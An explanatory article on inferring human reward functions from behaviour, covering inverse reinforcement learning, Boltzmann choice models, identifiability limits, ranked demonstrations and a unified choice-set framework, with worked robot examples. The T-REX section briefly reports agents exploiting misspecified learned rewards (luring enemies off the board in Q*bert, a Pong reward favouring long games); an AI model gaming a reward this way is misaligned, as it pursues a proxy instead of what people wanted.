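# Inferring what people want from many kinds of behaviour

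## What it means to infer a goal from behaviour

Reward inference means estimating what a person wants from what they do, in a form that a machine can act on. It is mostly a subject within machine learning and robotics, where its oldest branch is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a numerical score, and a machine searches, largely by trial and error, for behaviour that scores well. IRL starts with the behaviour and looks for a score that would explain it.

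The practical reason to infer a reward function, the score an agent tries to maximise, from behaviour is that a good one is hard to write. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving. A driver balances many considerations at once, and it may be difficult to state exactly how they trade off, but an expert can still show how to drive. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 1998 definition of inverse reinforcement learning. The task is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it could sense, and a model of the environment.

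### The terms, through one robot

A household robot is carrying groceries from the front door to the kitchen on a rainy day. Its wheels are muddy, and there is a pale rug in the hall. The route across the rug is four metres long, and the route around it is five.

A *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, whether it holds the bag, whether its wheels are muddy and whether the rug is clean. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as rolling forward or setting down the bag. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from the start of the task to its end, here from door to kitchen. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each possible action. For example, part of a policy might be to go round the rug when the wheels are muddy and across it when they are dry.

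A *reward function* assigns every trajectory a number that measures how good it is for the person. Suppose the rug's owner gains ten points when the groceries arrive, loses one point for each metre the robot travels (it is slow and in the way) and loses two if mud gets on the rug. Then the route across the rug earns 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 points and the route round it earns 10 − 5 = 5. The points are a modelling device, and the person need not have these numbers in mind.

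*Regret* is how much reward the machine loses, measured by the person's true reward function, when it acts on the reward function it has inferred. If the robot wrongly infers that mud does not matter, it crosses the rug, and the regret is one point.

Much of the early work treats the reward as a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable properties of a trajectory. Inferring the reward then means finding the weights. Here the features are arrival (weight 10), metres travelled (−1) and mud on the rug (−2). *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses a similar rug as its running example, with weights for avoiding the rug, not getting dirty and reaching the goal.

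### Why infer a reward when a machine could copy

The obvious alternative to inferring a goal is imitation. The simplest form is behaviour cloning, in which an engineer records the action a person took in each state and fits a policy to those pairs, as one would train a program to label photographs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) traces it to ALVINN, a 1988 driving system that learned to mimic human drivers. Cloning needs no reward function and no model of how actions affect the world.

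Copying recorded behaviour runs into trouble when something changes. Suppose the robot has only recorded its owner on rainy days, walking round the rug in muddy boots. On a dry day, the best route under the owner's reward function is straight across, which scores six points against five for the detour, so a robot that repeats the detour loses a point on every trip. A robot that has the reward function can work out the better route. It can also find good options that depend on abilities the owner lacks. If the robot can wipe its own wheels and loses half a point for doing so, then wiping and crossing scores 5.5 on a rainy day. That is more than either of the original routes, but no recording of the owner shows it.

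Ramachandran and Amir make this argument in general terms, saying that the reward function determines the best policy and that a machine can compute a new policy when the environment changes. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds, following Russell, that slight changes can spoil a copied policy, such as a change in how reliably actions have their usual effect. Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes in its introduction to the field.

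However, an inferred reward function carries over to new situations only to the extent that it captures what the person cares about. If the owner walks round the rug because it is old and fragile, the rainy-day recordings look exactly the same, and a robot that crosses the rug on a dry day has generalised from the wrong reason. Unlike copying, the method also needs a model of the environment and a planner that can work out good behaviour for each candidate reward. For a task that never changes, done by a machine much like the person, copying may well be the better choice.

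Some users want to learn the reward function for its own sake, not to have a machine do a task. Ramachandran and Amir mention models of animal and human learning, and poker programs that could benefit from knowing which hands an opponent prefers.

### Behaviour as evidence

Since many reward functions could lie behind the same act, it makes sense to treat the act as evidence and to keep track of how strongly it favours each candidate. Bayes' rule does the bookkeeping. Write $r$ for a candidate reward function and $c$ for what the person did:

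$$P(r \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

The *prior*, $P(r)$, is how plausible the candidate was before anyone watched the person. The *human model*, $P(c \mid r)$, is the probability that a person with that reward function would behave this way. The left-hand side, the *posterior*, is the updated belief, and it becomes the prior for the next observation. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one.

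Priors can hold real knowledge. Ramachandran and Amir suggest one in which most states have negligible reward, for worlds where few things matter, and another in which a few states have high reward and the rest low, for tasks with a goal to reach. But most of the work falls to the human model. An observer who assumed that people always take the best option would have to rule out the true reward function after a single lapse. The usual remedy is the *Boltzmann choice rule*, which takes its name from a distribution in physics:

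$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

The sum runs over the options the person is assumed to have had. Better options are exponentially more likely to be chosen, but every option has some probability. The number β, the *rationality level*, sets how reliably the person picks better options. With two options worth 1 and 0, the person picks the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta})$, which is 50% at β = 0, where the choice is random, 73% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5.

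In the hall example, suppose the robot considers two possibilities, that mud loses two points or that it loses none. Under either one, the better route scores exactly one point more than the other, so the same percentages apply. The robot starts with a 10% belief that mud matters, then sees its owner walk round the rug in muddy boots.

| β | Chance that the owner takes the better route | Belief that mud matters after one trip round | After three trips round |
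|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 69% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% | over 99.9% |

Each trip round multiplies the odds that mud matters by $e^{\beta}$, about 2.7 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 5. The assumed β therefore determines how much the robot learns from the same walk down the hall. At β = 0 it learns nothing. As β grows without limit, the rule becomes a hard constraint, and the robot discards every reward function under which some other option would have been better. β has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves every probability unchanged.

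The choice of an exponential is partly a matter of convenience and habit; Jeon and colleagues note that psychologists and economists use the same rule. They also derive it by assuming only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, and then taking the most spread-out distribution that fits. The result is the Boltzmann rule, in which a wider margin means a lower β. This makes the rule a reasonable default for someone whose mistakes have no known pattern, although the derivation does not show that no pattern exists.

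The robot still has to act while unsure which reward function is right. Ramachandran and Amir proved that it minimises expected regret (which they call "policy loss") by averaging the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and following the best policy for that average. After three trips at β = 1, the average penalty for mud is 0.69 × 2, or about 1.4 points, which outweighs the extra metre, so the robot goes round. After one trip, the average penalty is under half a point, so it crosses. The theorem covers a robot that must choose a policy using the evidence it already has, without stopping to ask questions.

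Researchers also have to decide what counts as an option. Ramachandran and Amir apply the exponential rule to single actions, scoring each by the reward that would follow if the person acted optimally afterwards. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies it to whole trajectories. The paper gives an example with three equally good roads from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Applying the rule to whole trajectories gives each road a probability of one third. Applying it to single actions gives the road that branches off alone a half and the other two a quarter each, although a driver has no reason to favour that road.

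Ziebart and colleagues tested the difference on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described routes by 22 features such as road type, speed and kinds of turn, learned weights from a fifth of the usable trips, and predicted the routes of the other 7,403. A model that picks the fastest route matched 72.4% of the distance drivers covered. The action-by-action model matched 77.3% and the whole-trajectory model 78.8%. Learning the drivers' trade-offs therefore helped much more than the choice between the two versions of the rule. The test measured how well each model predicted routes, which is weaker than checking what the drivers wanted, because different weights can predict much the same driving.

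### From control theory to language models

Control engineers posed the problem decades before it had its present name. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy and asked which criterion would lead to it. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, gave a complete analysis for a restricted class of linear systems. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) begins its short history of the field with Kalman's work. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, asked what, if anything, a human operator at the controls is optimising. Their data were inconclusive, but they also saw that any control system, even an unstable one, counts as optimal if the criterion can be chosen freely.

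Ng and Russell brought the problem into reinforcement learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and met the same difficulty, which they called degeneracy. Any given policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions, always including the one that is zero everywhere. They used a heuristic to choose from this set, preferring rewards under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms the alternatives. Bayesian IRL, in 2007, kept the whole set and assigned probabilities to the reward functions in it. Maximum-entropy IRL, in 2008, looked for the highest-entropy distribution over trajectories that reproduces the features of the demonstrations, which is where its exponential rule comes from. All of these methods learned from people, or simulated experts, performing the task. Researchers later extended the work to comparisons, pushes on a robot's arm, the off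 switch and even the state of a room. Jeon and colleagues proposed treating all of these as choices from a set of options, each corresponding to some robot behaviour.

Comparisons have since become the most widely used signal because of language models. Sun and van der Schaar apply the older vocabulary to these models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and the trajectory is the finished answer. Only the reward is missing, because no rule can score an answer's helpfulness as one can score a game of Go. Developers therefore fit a *reward model*, usually a neural network, to people's judgements about which of two answers is better, then train the assistant to score well on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes this as the standard two-stage framework for aligning large language models and also covers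 newer methods that skip the separate reward model.

A reward learned in one project can also be reused in another. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, takes its reward from a publicly available reward model and collects no new human labels. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward models behind them use the two-option Boltzmann formula with β set to 1 and are fitted to pairs of replies that trained annotators ranked by how engaging they found them. These models therefore estimate what annotators find engaging, which may differ from what the person in the chat wants.

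## Where learning from demonstrations alone breaks down

Reward models for chat assistants learn mostly from comparisons, but the earliest methods had only demonstrations, in which a person performs the task the way the machine should. A demonstration usually contains many decisions, so the human model has to give a probability for the whole sequence. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, write it in a form that goes back to Ramachandran and Amir:

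$$P(\xi \mid r) = \prod_{(s,a)\in \xi} \frac{e^{\beta Q_r(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q_r(s,b)}}$$

Here ξ is the demonstrated trajectory, each pair (*s*, *a*) is a state the person was in and the action they took there, and *b* runs over the actions available in that state. Each factor is the Boltzmann rule with *Q* in place of the reward. $Q_r(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect, under the candidate reward function *r*, from taking action *a* in state *s* and then acting as well as possible until the end. (Most authors also discount later rewards, multiplying by a number γ slightly below one for each step of delay.)

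*Q* is needed because it can distinguish actions that have the same immediate reward. In the hall on a rainy day, the first metre towards the rug and the first metre towards the detour each lose one point, but their *Q*-values are 4 and 5 because *Q* counts the mud and the distance still to come. Computing *Q* requires solving a planning problem for every candidate reward, which kept early Bayesian methods to small tasks. Baur and colleagues avoid this by training a neural network to estimate *Q* alongside the reward.

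A long demonstration can be very strong evidence because the probabilities of its steps multiply. Suppose a person makes 20 two-way decisions with β = 1. Under one candidate reward, the chosen action was better by one point each time, and under another the two actions were equally good. The demonstration then favours the first candidate by about 2,000 to one. But if the human model is wrong about a habit that affects all 20 decisions, the wrong candidate can gain by the same factor.

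### Different rewards, same behaviour

No demonstration by a perfect planner can rule out Ng and Russell's all-zero reward. The Boltzmann model handles this case better because it predicts that a person with this reward would act at random, so any consistent habit is evidence against it. Other ambiguities remain even with unlimited data and a correct human model. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which ones in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

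A demonstrator who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than one who never does. If the rug's owner always goes round it in muddy boots, a mud penalty of 1.1 points fits as well as one of 1,000, and doubling every reward wouldn't change the owner's choice. If the owner instead goes round on 73% of rainy days, and the robot knows that β is 1, then going round must be worth one point more than walking across. Since the detour loses one point, the mud penalty must be two. In general, Boltzmann behaviour with a known β determines the scale of the reward. In practice β is rarely known, and without it the demonstrations don't determine the scale.

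Even a known β leaves room for *potential shaping*, a change to the reward that Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Pick any function Φ that gives each state a number, with zero at the end of the task, and add a term to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′*:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Every *Q*-value in state *s* then falls by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the differences between actions and all the probabilities in the likelihood stay the same. For example, suppose Φ is 3 on the rug and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting. The owner now gains three points for stepping onto the rug and loses them on stepping off. A robot that acts on this reward behaves correctly, in this hall or any other. But someone who reads the reward to find out what the owner likes would conclude that the owner enjoys stepping onto rugs.

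A change that Skalse and colleagues call *S′-redistribution* can do more damage. An action may have several possible outcomes, and the demonstrations only constrain the average reward over them. Suppose muddy wheels leave a mark on three crossings out of four. Here are three candidate rewards that no amount of watching in the original hall can separate, since the detour is worth 5 and crossing is worth 4.5 under each of them:

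| What the owner minds | Points if there is a mark | Points if there is no mark | Value of crossing in the original hall | Value of crossing with wheels that never leave a mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mark | −2 | 0 | 4.5 | 6 |
| The crossing itself | −1.5 | −1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| A crossing that leaves no mark | 0 | −6 | 4.5 | 0 |

With the new wheels, a robot that inferred the first reward would cross, and one that inferred either of the others would go round. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that demonstrations don't constrain the expected reward at all wherever the new environment's outcome probabilities differ from the old ones. The result holds only if rewards can depend on where an action leads. A programmer can exclude such rewards in advance, but the demonstrations can't confirm that assumption.

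The ambiguity is harmless if the machine only needs an optimal policy for the environment in which it watched the person, because every reward that fits gives an acceptable policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) contrasts this use with learning a person's true preferences, which requires the inferred reward itself to be right. It also cites Cao and colleagues (2021), who show that data from several environments reduce the ambiguity. For the household robot, watching the owner on a dry day would distinguish one who minds mud from one who thinks the rug is fragile.

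### Situations the demonstrator never enters

Suppose the robot drops the bag and the eggs break. It could clean the floor first or carry the rest of the groceries to the kitchen. The owner never dropped a bag in the recordings, so they don't show which the owner would prefer.

Skalse and colleagues show how little optimal demonstrations reveal about states the demonstrator never visits. Rewards there can take almost any value, provided they don't make those states attractive to enter. The owner's recordings imply that dropping the bag is no better than holding it, but they don't show what to do afterwards. With unlimited data, a Boltzmann-rational person would eventually visit every reachable state. Real recordings are much too short for that, especially with a skilled demonstrator. At β = 5, a person choosing between two actions picks one that is worse by three points about once in three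 million tries. Recordings of better demonstrators therefore contain fewer mistakes and fewer examples of how to recover from them.

A learning algorithm still has to assign some reward to the unseen states. One option is to let a neural network generalise. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that when a method learns a reward once and then trains a policy against it, training can take the machine into states absent from the demonstrations. The network's reward estimates there are unchecked, and training the policy for high reward will tend to lead it to states where those estimates are too high.

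A more cautious option is to score unfamiliar states near zero, but this can keep the learner from finding anything better than what it saw. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a small grid world. The demonstrator reaches the goal by walking along the top row and down the right-hand column, but the learner can also move diagonally. A method that scored unfamiliar states near zero stayed on the demonstrated path, as did the other standard methods tested.

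### Showing what one cannot do

The grid world is a toy version of a practical problem. A robot arm can move all its joints at once, but an operator with a joystick can often move it along only one axis at a time, switching modes in between. Even an expert's demonstrations are then slow and broken into segments. Palan (2019) says in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* that IRL often struggles in robotics because high-quality demonstrations are hard to get.

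The denominator of the likelihood formula sums over the actions the person could have taken. The inference goes wrong if a programmer includes every action the robot can take instead of only those the joystick allows. The model then treats each pause to switch axes as a free choice, so rewards that favour pausing fit the recording better.

Li and colleagues avoid this problem by ignoring the operator's actions. They train a network to score each demonstrated state by how soon the goal followed. A state *k* steps before the end gets $\delta^k$, where δ is a number below one (with δ = 0.95, a state ten steps from the end scores about 0.60). The reward for a move is the rise in this score. To decide whether to trust the network on an unfamiliar state, they run it several times with random parts switched off and check how much the scores vary. When the robot's own path runs between two trusted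 states, the states in between get interpolated scores, so the robot can also be rewarded for following routes that the operator never took.

In a simulated maze where the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the robot's acceleration, the robot reached the goal every time with this method and 12% of the time with behaviour cloning. When a real robot arm had to pick up an object, it took 12 seconds with this method and 100 seconds with the cloned policy.

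I̶t is a large gain, but it comes from an assumption as well as from the data.

Li and colleagues assume that the person wants to reach a particular goal state, and their method gives more reward for reaching it sooner. If an operator moved a robot arm slowly because it was holding a full cup, the method would train that caution away. They note that the method doesn't suit tasks without a clear end state.

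### Wanting something other than what one does

A person may do a task well and still want the machine to do it differently. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile track. In a later session, they rode as passengers through some of the same traffic situations in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that people wouldn't recognise their own driving. They scored how defensive each style was using features such as following distance and speed in turns.

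On average, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. But in each situation, 80 to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, and 46 to 67% were wrong about which one that was. The style people preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they thought was their own, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style.

The study was small, most participants were under 25, and the simulator didn't move. The difference was significant in only two of the four test situations. In one of the others, the average choice was more aggressive than the participants' own driving, partly because several of them drove more defensively than any of the options they could choose from.

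Later studies lean the same way but don't all agree:

- Hajiseyedjavadi, Boer and Romano (2022), in *Effect of environmental factors and individual differences on subjective evaluation*, found that 24 people gave more positive feedback to a replay of their own drive than to three other controllers. The difference was statistically significant only against the fastest one.
- Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a high-fidelity simulator with 32 people who completed the test. They found a preference for a more passive style and could not confirm that people prefer their own.
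- Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let 14 people adjust the automated driving themselves. The result was slower and smoother than their manual driving, with larger gaps to the car ahead. It also kept closer to the middle of the lane, but lane position wasn't among the listed settings, so that difference may come from the controller.

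A car trained on its owner's driving would probably be too assertive for many owners, though the samples are too small to estimate how many. One explanation is that being driven feels different from driving. Basu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred lower speeds when they weren't in control. If so, the drivers need not be making any mistake (systematic bias is a separate problem), and the error is in treating their driving as a demonstration of how the car should drive.

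One could instead ask people to demonstrate the style they want. In *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023) had 42 people drive half of a German motorway route normally and half as they would like an automated car to drive. Such driving fits the idea of a demonstration much better, but the method only works if people can drive the way they want the car to, which Basu and colleagues doubt.

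### Doing better than the demonstrator

Despite these problems, a skilled demonstration can rule out many rewards at once. A driver who passes 20 junctions with three exits each has picked one of about 3.5 billion routes, while someone who compares two routes only picks between those two. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes demonstrations as an informative but noisy picture of what the person wants, and comparisons as a way to settle the details. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) includes a theorem that the most efficient order is demonstrations first, then actively chosen comparisons.

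Poor demonstrations can also be useful if someone ranks them. Standard IRL looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal, so a machine that learns from a clumsy player tends to play clumsily. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. T-REX trains a network to give every state a reward, adds up the rewards over each trajectory, and applies the two-option Boltzmann formula to the totals. Training raises the probability that the formula assigns to the higher-ranked trajectory. A single ranked pair rules out the all-zero reward, which would make the two trajectories equally good.

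For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues took 12 recordings of a partly trained program and ranked them by true score. They hid the score from the reward network, then trained a new player on the learned reward. The table compares the new player's average score with that of the best of the 12 recordings and that of a form of behaviour cloning that, like T-REX, uses only the screen images.

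| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, but a high score didn't always mean it had learned the right reward. In Q*bert, the learned reward predicted true scores poorly, and the agent trained on it did well by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games than for winning. With recordings of novice human players, T-REX beat the best human demonstration in three of five games.

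The rankings don't need to be perfect. When online workers ranked the program's recordings, they got 63% to 88% of the pairs right, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. But a ranking is additional information, so these results don't show that demonstrations alone are enough. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues more generally that exceeding an expert requires some additional signal.

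Later methods mostly differ in where they get that signal. D-REX, a 2020 follow-up to T-REX, trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the policy's actions, and assumes that more noise means worse play. This produces a ranking without any human effort. *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) explains why D-REX struggles with long or competitive tasks. D-REX compares short snippets, which may come from different parts of a task, such as attacking and defending. It also pairs snippets so that the better one never starts earlier than the worse one. The network therefore learns that reward rises with time, which doesn't suit games where a player's position can get worse.

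Crowley and colleagues compare whole games instead, and require the learned reward to be higher at a winning final position than at the starting position, and lower at a losing one. Their method learned much better rewards than D-REX for a simulated game of capture-the-flag between boats, and they ran the resulting policies on real boats in Boston. However, the method discards any ranked pair that contradicts the game's score, so it needs a score or a test of success, which many everyday tasks lack.

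Human demonstrations remain harder to learn from than artificial ones. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) reports that its method learned to land a simulated spacecraft from human demonstrations, while the other imitation methods tested appeared unable to. *Imitating the Imperfect* drops the human ranking and the noise assumption, and estimates how skilled different demonstrators are from the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) is more cautious. It starts from a stated limit on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance and keeps every reward function consistent with that limit. Comparisons can then narrow the set further.

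## One formula for many kinds of signal

The owner of a household robot might demonstrate a route, choose between two other routes on a screen, push the robot's arm away from a vase and hit the stop button. Each act gives some information about what the owner wants, but the likelihood formula for demonstrations covers only the first. Earlier papers mostly used a separate method for each signal. Jeon and colleagues replace these methods with one model of human behaviour by treating every signal as a choice from a set of options. They call a piece of behaviour a *reward-rational choice* if it can be interpreted as an approximately reward-maximising choice from that set.

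### Choice sets and groundings

A modeller starts by writing down the *choice set*, meaning the options the person picked from. In a comparison, the person sees both options. In a demonstration, nobody lists the options, so the modeller assumes the person could have chosen any possible trajectory. Jeon and colleagues call such a set implicit. The stop button's implicit set has two options, pressing it and leaving it alone. The set has to include leaving it alone because, if pressing were the only option, the person would press the button regardless of what they wanted, and the press would carry no information.

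Rewards belong to trajectories, and a button press or a sentence isn't a trajectory. The *grounding*, written ψ, maps each option to a robot trajectory, or to a probability distribution over trajectories when several would fit. The Boltzmann rule then applies to the grounded options:

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

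Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the choice set, *c* is the option the person picked, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average reward over the trajectories ξ that ψ assigns to an option. When each option maps to a single trajectory, the formula becomes the ordinary Boltzmann rule with $r(\psi(c))$ in place of $r(c)$.

The table gives the choice set and grounding that Jeon and colleagues propose for eight signals.

| Signal | Choice set | What each option maps to |
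|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Itself |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | Itself |
| Correction (a push on the robot) | Every push the person could have given at that moment | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Stopping | Press stop, or do nothing | Stop: what the robot has done so far, then standing still to the end. Nothing: the planned trajectory |
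| Language | Every instruction that makes sense for the task | A random pick from the trajectories that fit the instruction |
| Written objective | Every reward function the designer might have written | What a robot pursuing that objective would do in the training environment |
| Praise or punishment | Praise, or punish | Praise: what the robot did. Punishment: what the person had expected it to do |
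| State of the world | Every state the room could be in | A random pick from the past human trajectories that end in that state |

For demonstrations and comparisons, the grounding changes nothing because the options are already trajectories. The other rows took more work, and some of them differ from the methods that first used the signal. For instance, earlier work treated the off switch as a one-shot game in which the robot either takes a single action or doesn't, and Jeon and colleagues extended this to a stop partway through a task. Their version of the last row only approximates the original method, which added up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have produced the state of the room. Theirs averages the rewards of those pasts before applying the exponential.

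The same method can handle signals that don't exist yet. For example, Jeon and colleagues imagine asking a person to mark the best stretch of a robot's trajectory. The choice set is every stretch of that length, each stretch maps to itself, and the formula gives the likelihood of the person's choice. Jeon and colleagues don't expect every kind of feedback to fit this method.

### A comparison and a stop, worked through

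A smaller version of the hall shows the arithmetic. Let the reward of a route be minus its length, minus *w* for each cell of rug it crosses. The robot knows that *w* is either 0, meaning the owner doesn't care about the rug, or 2, and it starts by treating the two values as equally likely. The route across the rug has length 4 and covers two rug cells, so its reward is −4 if *w* = 0 and −8 if *w* = 2. The route around the rug has length 6 and covers no rug cells, so its reward is −6 in both cases. Let β = 0.5.

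The robot shows the owner both routes, and the owner picks the one round the rug. If *w* = 2, this is the better route by two points, and the probability of picking it is $1/(1+e^{-0.5 \times 2})$, or 0.73. If *w* = 0, it is the worse route by two points, and the probability is 0.27. Since the two values of *w* were equally likely before the choice, the probability that *w* = 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.73.

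Now suppose the robot sets off across the rug anyway, on a plan it made before it had this answer, and the owner presses stop. The route round the rug isn't in the choice set this time, because the button can't produce it. The owner can only stop the robot or let it cross. Say that standing in the hall with the groceries is worth −7 under either value of *w*. If *w* = 2, stopping beats crossing by one point and has probability 0.62. If *w* = 0, stopping throws away three points and has probability 0.18. Bayes' rule gives

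$$P(w = 2) = \frac{0.73 \times 0.62}{0.73 \times 0.62 + 0.27 \times 0.18} = 0.90$$

The stop changes the odds by a factor of 3.4, compared with 2.7 for the comparison. Most of the stop's effect comes from how much someone who didn't mind the rug would lose by it.

Multiplying the two likelihoods is an instance of a general rule. For *n* signals of any kind,

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid r, \mathcal{C}_i)$$

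where each signal has its own choice set, grounding and rationality level. The order doesn't matter, so a stop followed by a comparison also ends at 0.90. Baur and colleagues build on this in their method and point out that nobody has to set by hand how much the comparisons count against the demonstrations. The values of β do much of that weighting, though, and somebody has to choose or estimate them.

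### Choices as constraints

In the limit of very large β, where the Boltzmann rule becomes a hard constraint, the formula turns into a list of inequalities:

$$r(\psi(c)) \ge r(\psi(c')) \quad \text{for every } c' \in \mathcal{C}$$

Now suppose *w* can be any number from zero up. If the owner never errs, picking the route round the rug requires −6 ≥ −4 − 2*w*, so *w* is at least 1. Pressing stop requires −7 ≥ −4 − 2*w*, so *w* is at least 1.5. The robot keeps every value that satisfies both conditions, which means every value from 1.5 up.

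When there are several features to weigh, each comparison divides the space of possible weights along a flat boundary, and the robot keeps one side. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot arm that must trade off efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They started with 1,371 candidate sets of weights. An objective written to work in two training scenes left many candidates, some of which produced bad motions in two new scenes, for instance by passing too close to the person. After one improved trajectory and one comparison, all the remaining candidates gave the right motion in all four scenes. The example was hand-picked and assumes a person who makes no errors, so it gives little idea of how many questions a real user would have to answer.

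Some kinds of signal rule out more possible reward weights than others. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds in a small grid world, using a simulated teacher who knows the true reward and never errs. After five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest volume of possible weights, because each one ranks the demonstrated path above many alternatives at once. Stops left the largest volume.

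With unlimited feedback, the order changed, and comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Unlimited comparisons rank every trajectory against every other, including those with different starting points. Demonstrations show only that the best trajectory from each starting point beats the others from that point, not which of two poor trajectories is worse. A stop compares a trajectory with a shortened version of itself, so it gives information only about the features that occur along that trajectory.

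Larian and colleagues proved that comparisons do better when a teacher answers every possible question. But when they drew a limited number of questions at random in a grid world with lava, stops did better than comparisons. Stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, while two random trajectories seldom differed in how much lava they touched.

Hard constraints are easy to compute with, but they don't allow for slips. If the absent-minded owner once picked the route across the rug, that choice would require *w* to be at most 1, and no value would satisfy all three inequalities. In the original example, with two possible values of *w* and β at 0.5, the same slip lowers the belief that *w* = 2 from 0.90 to 0.77.

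### Someone who settles for nearly the best

To derive the Boltzmann rule, Jeon and colleagues start with a person whose choices fall, on average, ε short of the best available reward.

If three routes are worth −6, −7 and −8 and ε is half a point, many patterns of choice have the required average of −6.5. The person might take the best route half the time and the middle one the other half, or the best route three times in four and otherwise the worst. Choosing the first pattern means assuming that the person never takes the worst route, and choosing the second means assuming that they never take the middle one, though nobody has observed either habit.

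To avoid building in such habits, Jeon and colleagues choose the pattern with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, described the result of this principle as "the least biased estimate possible on the given information". Write $p(c)$ for the probability of option *c*. The problem is to maximise

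$$-\sum_{c} p(c) \log p(c)$$

while the probabilities add up to one and the average reward, $\sum_c p(c)\, r(\psi(c))$, stays at ε below the best. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each condition, λ to the first and β to the second, and sets the derivative for each $p(c)$ to zero:

$$-\log p(c) - 1 + \lambda + \beta\, r(\psi(c)) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p(c) \propto e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}$$

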